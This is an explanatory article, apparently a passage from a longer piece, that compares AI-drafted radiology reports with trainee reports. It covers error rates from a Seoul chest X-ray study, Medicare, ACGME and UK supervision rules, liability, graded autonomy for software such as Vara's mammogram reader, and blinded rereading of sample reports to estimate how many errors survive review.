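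Such warnings are a good reply to the worry about scale, but they work better for false alarms than for omissions. A radiologist can quickly check whether a reported nodule is really a nipple. If the warning is that the software misses nodules, the radiologist has to search both lungs as if there were no draft, which uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save. Warnings also have to match the model and version in use, and they cannot help with findings that radiologists miss too. Neither the five models in Seoul nor the original reports identified any of the ten cases of miliary nodules (tiny nodules scattered through the lungs).

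### A missed nodule and an invented one

Suppose a patient with a cough has a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia and an 8 mm nodule partly behind a rib. The trainee describes the pneumonia in the draft but leaves out the nodule. Trainees' misses often occur in this setting. Diagnostic Imaging describes an Iowa study of 336 findings that trainees missed on emergency scans, mostly CT and MRI. Of these missed findings, 55% accompanied another abnormal finding. Twenty of the 336 were lung nodules.

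The attending may know that this trainee tends to stop searching after finding one problem, and so may look again. Otherwise, nothing in the report suggests the missed nodule. Being able to question the trainee helps little, since neither of them has a reason to bring up the nodule.

An AI draft that omits the same nodule gives the radiologist no more information. The radiologist might know from experience that the software misses nodules behind ribs, but is less likely to know its usual errors if the hospital does not track them. The draft may also make the radiologist search less carefully, as the AI's mistaken all-clears did in the mammogram study, though a trainee's draft could do the same. The one clear disadvantage of the AI draft is that if the radiologist misses the nodule, no other doctor has looked at the X-ray.

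Suppose a draft reports a nodule that is really a nipple shadow. A trainee might write "possible nodule, may be nipple shadow", and the attending can see which shadow the trainee meant and delete the phrase. An AI draft might contain "8 mm nodule in the right lower lung". If the software marks the spot on the image, the radiologist can dismiss the finding almost as easily. Without a mark, the radiologist has to search that part of the lung and decide that nothing there fits the description. A cautious radiologist may leave the sentence in and recommend a CT scan.

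Experience seems to strongly affect whether a reader rejects an AI's false findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested readers with false AI marks on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as normal without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. An attending would therefore probably delete the invented nodule, but a trainee editing the same draft might not.

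The Seoul study shows how often each error might arise before review. It checked the X-ray reports against same-day CT scans, which showed a nodule or mass in 112 patients and none in the other 366.

| Source of the report | Patients with a nodule whose report omitted it (of 112) | Patients without a nodule whose report mentioned one (of 366) |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists and trainees | 89 | 11 |
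| AIRead | 71 | 46 |
| MedGemma | 82 | 63 |
| MAIRA-2 | 104 | 7 |
| MedVersa | 108 | 6 |
| Lingshu | 111 | 2 |

The omissions look alarming partly because CT shows many nodules that an X-ray cannot. The counts are also per patient, so a report that put a nodule in the wrong lung could still be scored as correct.

The reviewer's task would depend on the model. Lingshu almost never reported a nodule, so it raised almost no false alarms, but the radiologist would have to find nearly all the nodules. AIRead found nodules in 18 more patients than the original reports did, but it also raised 35 more false alarms. The extra false alarms could be worth it if some of the 18 had early cancer. But more than half of AIRead's 87 nodule reports were false, and a radiologist who gets used to deleting false reports may delete some correct ones too.

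## Rules and checks built for trainee reports, and their use with AI drafts

The wording of a draft rarely shows where its errors are, so a hospital needs some assurance that the signer looked at the images and a way to find what the signer missed. For trainee reports, payment and accreditation rules cover the first need, and departments have built software, databases and meetings that partly cover the second.

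### What Medicare requires of the attending

The most concrete American rule is a condition of payment in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology* (2020), or 42 CFR 415.180. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays a doctor's fee for interpreting a scan if "a physician other than a resident" performs or reviews the interpretation. At training sites outside metropolitan areas, it may also pay when a trainee interprets the scan while the attending is present by video link.

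The regulation does not define a review. An earlier version required a record that the attending had interpreted the scan or gone over the trainee's interpretation with the trainee, but that paragraph is now blank. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, was more specific in *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), an update to its claims manual. If a trainee prepares and signs the report, the attending must state that they personally reviewed the image and the trainee's interpretation, and must either agree with the interpretation or edit it. Medicare does not pay if the attending only countersigns.

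For ordinary patient visits, the same manual lists notes that Medicare rejects, such as "Seen and agree" above a signature, because nobody could tell from them what the attending did. But a fuller statement takes little more effort. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) allows doctors to insert standard text with a single command, provided they add it themselves and the note also contains details specific to the patient. An attending who searched every image and one who glanced at a few could leave the same statement. The rule also sets no minimum time and does not require the attending to look at the images before reading the trainee's report.

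The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American training programmes, has separate rules on supervision. Its requirements define three levels:

- **Direct supervision:** the attending is with the trainee or follows the work live by video.
- **Indirect supervision:** the attending is elsewhere but immediately available to help.
- **Oversight:** the attending reviews the work and gives feedback after the patient has received care.

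An attending and a trainee reading a scan together at a workstation is direct supervision, and a morning overread is oversight. An AI draft does not fit any of the supervision levels well. A radiologist normally reviews it before anyone acts on it, which is stricter than oversight, but the software cannot call an attending for help with a difficult scan.

### Whether AI drafts carry a matching duty

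Under the Medicare manual, if the attending's signature is the only one on a report, Medicare assumes that the attending personally performed the interpretation. Software does not sign its drafts, so if Medicare makes the same assumption about them, a radiologist who signs an AI draft without reading it will submit a claim that looks the same as one for a scan read from scratch. By contrast, a claim involving a trainee carries a code, the GC modifier, showing that someone else took part.

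The FDA decides which products companies may sell and requires instructions for their use, but it does not prescribe what a radiologist must record when signing a report. The leading American AI drafting products were still investigational in late 2026.

The American College of Radiology's council approved its first practice parameter for AI at its 2026 annual meeting (American College of Radiology, 2026). Such documents normally take effect on 1 October that year. The text put to the council, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends that only physicians who could do the same work without AI should use it, and that they should be able to judge whether its output is valid. That seems to rule out a trainee finalizing an AI draft alone. The text also advises practices not to pass on AI output until such a physician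 has incorporated it into the normal reporting process, which would discourage sending unreviewed drafts to emergency doctors.

The college recommends extra oversight for software outside FDA regulation, including systems that hospitals build themselves. But it does not ask the radiologist to state for each draft that they personally reviewed the images. It also says its parameters are educational and do not set a legal standard of care.

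The closest match to the Medicare duty is in the reporting standards of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, under which AI-generated content should be "clearly identified and verified by a named human author". The College presents these standards as the expected level of care for everyone who reports scans. They already matter in practice, since 11% of UK radiology departments use AI to draft reports, according to Digital Health News' *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR*.

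| | Trainee report: Medicare | AI draft: US professional guidance | AI draft: UK professional guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer should do | Review the image and the trainee's interpretation, then agree or edit | Judge whether the output is valid before using it | Verify the content |
| What the record should show | A statement of personal review | A standardized log of AI output accepted, rejected or overridden | Which content came from AI, and the name of the person who verified it |
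| Built-in penalty | No payment | None | None |

A second edition of the Royal College of Radiologists' workflow guidance, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, was out for consultation in 2026. The draft would add that radiologists must verify the accuracy and context of reports written by language models. It asks hospitals to have the AI analysis ready before the radiologist starts, but to protect trainees' learning, it recommends hiding AI output from them until they have formed their own opinion. The on-off switch used to hide the output would also let a consultant read the images before seeing the AI analysis.

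### Who answers for a missed error

When a trainee overlooks a fracture and the attending signs the report, the attending is accountable for the error. The trainee and the hospital may also face a claim. A radiologist who signs an AI draft is in much the same position. The draft British guidance, like its first edition, leaves medicolegal responsibility with radiologists whether or not they used AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*. The American parameter places responsibility and liability on both the practice and the physicians who use the software.

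Neither document assigns any blame to the developer. Under the British draft, vendors are expected to declare their algorithms' limitations, including sensitivity and specificity. This is useful to a careful radiologist, but it could also help a vendor argue that the radiologist was adequately warned. The American parameter describes malpractice liability as unclear for tools built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models used in many drafting systems.

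A radiologist who signs AI drafts is in a harder position than an attending who reviews a trainee's reports. The radiologist may have had no say in choosing the software or in how many drafts to sign per hour, and no second doctor has looked at the scan. Making the signer liable gives them a reason to check carefully but no extra time to do it.

### What comparison software would record

Departments learn about trainee errors in several ways. Attendings grade preliminary reports in their reading software, and the grades go into databases like those used in the large American discrepancy studies. At missed-case conferences, radiologists discuss errors that were discovered later. In some departments, software compares the preliminary and final versions of a report, without anyone assigning a grade.

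Comparison-Bot, which Amit Kalaria and Ross Filice described in 2016, is one of these programs. It works as follows:

1. The program collects each trainee's preliminary reports and the signed versions.
2. It highlights the wording that changed and draws attention to reports with more changes, particularly in the impression, the short conclusion at the end.
3. It emails each trainee a weekly summary, with links to the images.

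A hospital could run AI drafts through the same steps if it saved each draft before the radiologist edited it. The second step would need changes, because Northwestern's radiologists heavily reworded many of their drafts, and a program that looked for heavy editing would flag many harmless rewrites. A person or another AI model would have to separate corrections from changes of style.

Take the earlier example of a chest X-ray with a nodule partly behind a rib. Comparison software would record the following.

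| AI draft | Signed report | What the software records | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the nodule | Mentions it | A change | The radiologist caught an error |
| Omits the nodule | Omits it | No change | Both missed it |
| Mentions the nodule | Omits it | A change | The radiologist introduced an error |
| Mentions the nodule | Describes it in other words | A change | Nobody made an error |

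The second row matters most for safety, but its record looks the same as the record for a perfect draft. The American College of Radiology recommends keeping a log of accepted and rejected output, but that log has the same weakness.

The third step, the weekly email, needs a new recipient because a drafting model cannot learn from it as a trainee would. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* advises hospitals to make a named individual responsible for monitoring AI, and that person would be the obvious recipient.

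One advantage of software over trainees is that many hospitals use the same model, so they can pool their corrections and find weaknesses that would look like chance errors at any one hospital. The American College of Radiology is working on adding automated assessment of drafting models to Assess-AI, its national registry. But if that assessment uses the signed report as the correct answer, it will score a draft as correct when the model and the radiologist both missed the same finding.

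### Graded autonomy

Trainees gain independence in stages. The ACGME requires programme directors to judge each trainee's abilities against set criteria before giving them more responsibility, and radiology trainees need 12 months of training in the specialty before they take independent call. Programmes must also specify when a trainee has to contact the attending. An attending normally reviews even a senior trainee's overnight reports the next day, so the added independence only postpones review. Review of every report ends only when the trainee qualifies.

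Hospitals could give AI independence in the same way, one type of scan at a time. The Lithuanian company Oxipit planned something similar for ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when they show no abnormalities. The hospital first runs the software on past X-rays to see how many it could handle. Radiologists then validate its reports in live work before it reports alone.

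This suits software better than people in one respect. In the simulation study of attendings' habits, trainees had read an average of only 103 chest CTs each, too few to distinguish skill from luck. A model can read 100,000 old scans in a test, and a hospital can repeat the test on the same scans after every update. The hospital would need to do so because the old version's good results may not carry over to the new one.

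Granting independence by type of scan is probably too broad, however. In the Seoul comparison, AIRead made fewer serious errors than the original reports overall but still missed most nodules visible on CT, so a hospital that trusted it with all chest X-rays would also be relying on it to find nodules. It would be safer to grant independence for a narrow task and require the software to refer everything else to a radiologist, as a trainee must phone the attending about certain cases.

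The evidence for promotion also has to include something other than radiologists' corrections. Suppose an AI makes 40 major errors per 1,000 drafts every year. Radiologists correct 32 of them in the first year, then grow used to the software and correct only 16 in the second. If the hospital's threshold for independence is 20 corrections per 1,000 drafts, the software will pass in the second year because radiologists are catching fewer of its errors.

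### Vara's certification for normal mammograms

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports some screening mammograms as normal without any radiologist reading them. The certification covers only organized screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram and, by Vara's estimate, about 97% are normal. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram the software does not classify as clearly normal.

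This resembles graded autonomy because the task is narrow and the software can lose its independence. A monitoring system called ATMON tracks changes in equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates at each site. If these measures move outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight will not apply to such devices until August 2028, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, so Vara has built this monitoring before the requirement takes effect.

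The published evidence of competence is less satisfactory. Vara points to PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the company's AI and 5.7 without it. But as The Next Web notes, PRAIM tested radiologists who read with AI support and chose when to use it. Using PRAIM to justify autonomous reporting is like letting a trainee work alone because the reports they prepared with an attending were good. The body that certified the product may have seen better evidence, but Vara has not named that body.

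It is also uncertain how quickly monitoring would reveal missed cancers. When the software wrongly clears a woman, no radiologist disagrees with it, so the first sign may be a fall in the cancer detection rate. Suppose a site normally finds cancer in 6 of every 1,000 women, and the software starts to clear a tenth of the women whose cancers would have been found. The site would need roughly 130,000 screenings, or more than five years at 2,000 a month, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that fall from ordinary variation. If the fault affected every site that uses Vara, which the company says handle over 250,000 screenings a month in total, the combined figures could reveal it in about two weeks. The other signals might expose a local fault sooner, for example if a new mammography machine suddenly changed the share of women the software cleared.

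Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately, and whether they can will depend on national guidelines. Those guidelines will also have to specify who is responsible when the software misses a cancer. The British principle that radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility is hard to apply when no radiologist has seen the images.

### Rereading a random sample

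In September 2026, an independent British commission recommended continuous, real-world monitoring of healthcare AI, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). The usefulness of such monitoring for AI drafts depends on what hospitals monitor. Attendings' grades, comparison software and logs of overrides all measure disagreement between the drafter and the signer. Missed-case conferences uncover errors that both overlooked, but only those that someone later noticed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

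A hospital could estimate how many errors survive review by having another radiologist reread the images from a random sample of signed reports. The sample must include reports whose drafts nobody edited. The radiologist should not see the draft or the signed report before rereading the images, and a panel should settle any differences between the new reading and the signed report, because the new reading can be wrong too.

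Suppose radiologists sign 10,000 AI drafts, and the panel confirms that their edits corrected 200 major errors. A blinded rereading of 1,000 of the signed reports then finds 10 major errors left over from the drafts, which suggests about 100 in all 10,000. The catch rate is about 200 ÷ (200 + 100), or 67%. This estimate depends on only 10 errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 81%. The estimate is also likely to be somewhat too high, because the third reader will miss some of the same faint findings that the radiologists missed. Later scans, operations and biopsies can reveal some of these.

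Rereading need not take too much time. Northwestern's radiologists took about 189 seconds per X-ray without a draft and saved about 29 seconds with one. If each rereading takes 189 seconds, rereading one X-ray in 100 would use up about 6% of the time saved, not counting the panel's time. Rereading one in seven would use up nearly all of it.

Random rereading works less well for Vara's task, because missed cancers among cleared mammograms should be very rare. If one in 5,000 contained a cancer that a radiologist would have seen, rereading 10,000 would find only about two. Screening programmes would do better to follow every woman the software clears and re-examine the mammograms of those who develop cancer before their next screening, although that evidence can take years to collect.
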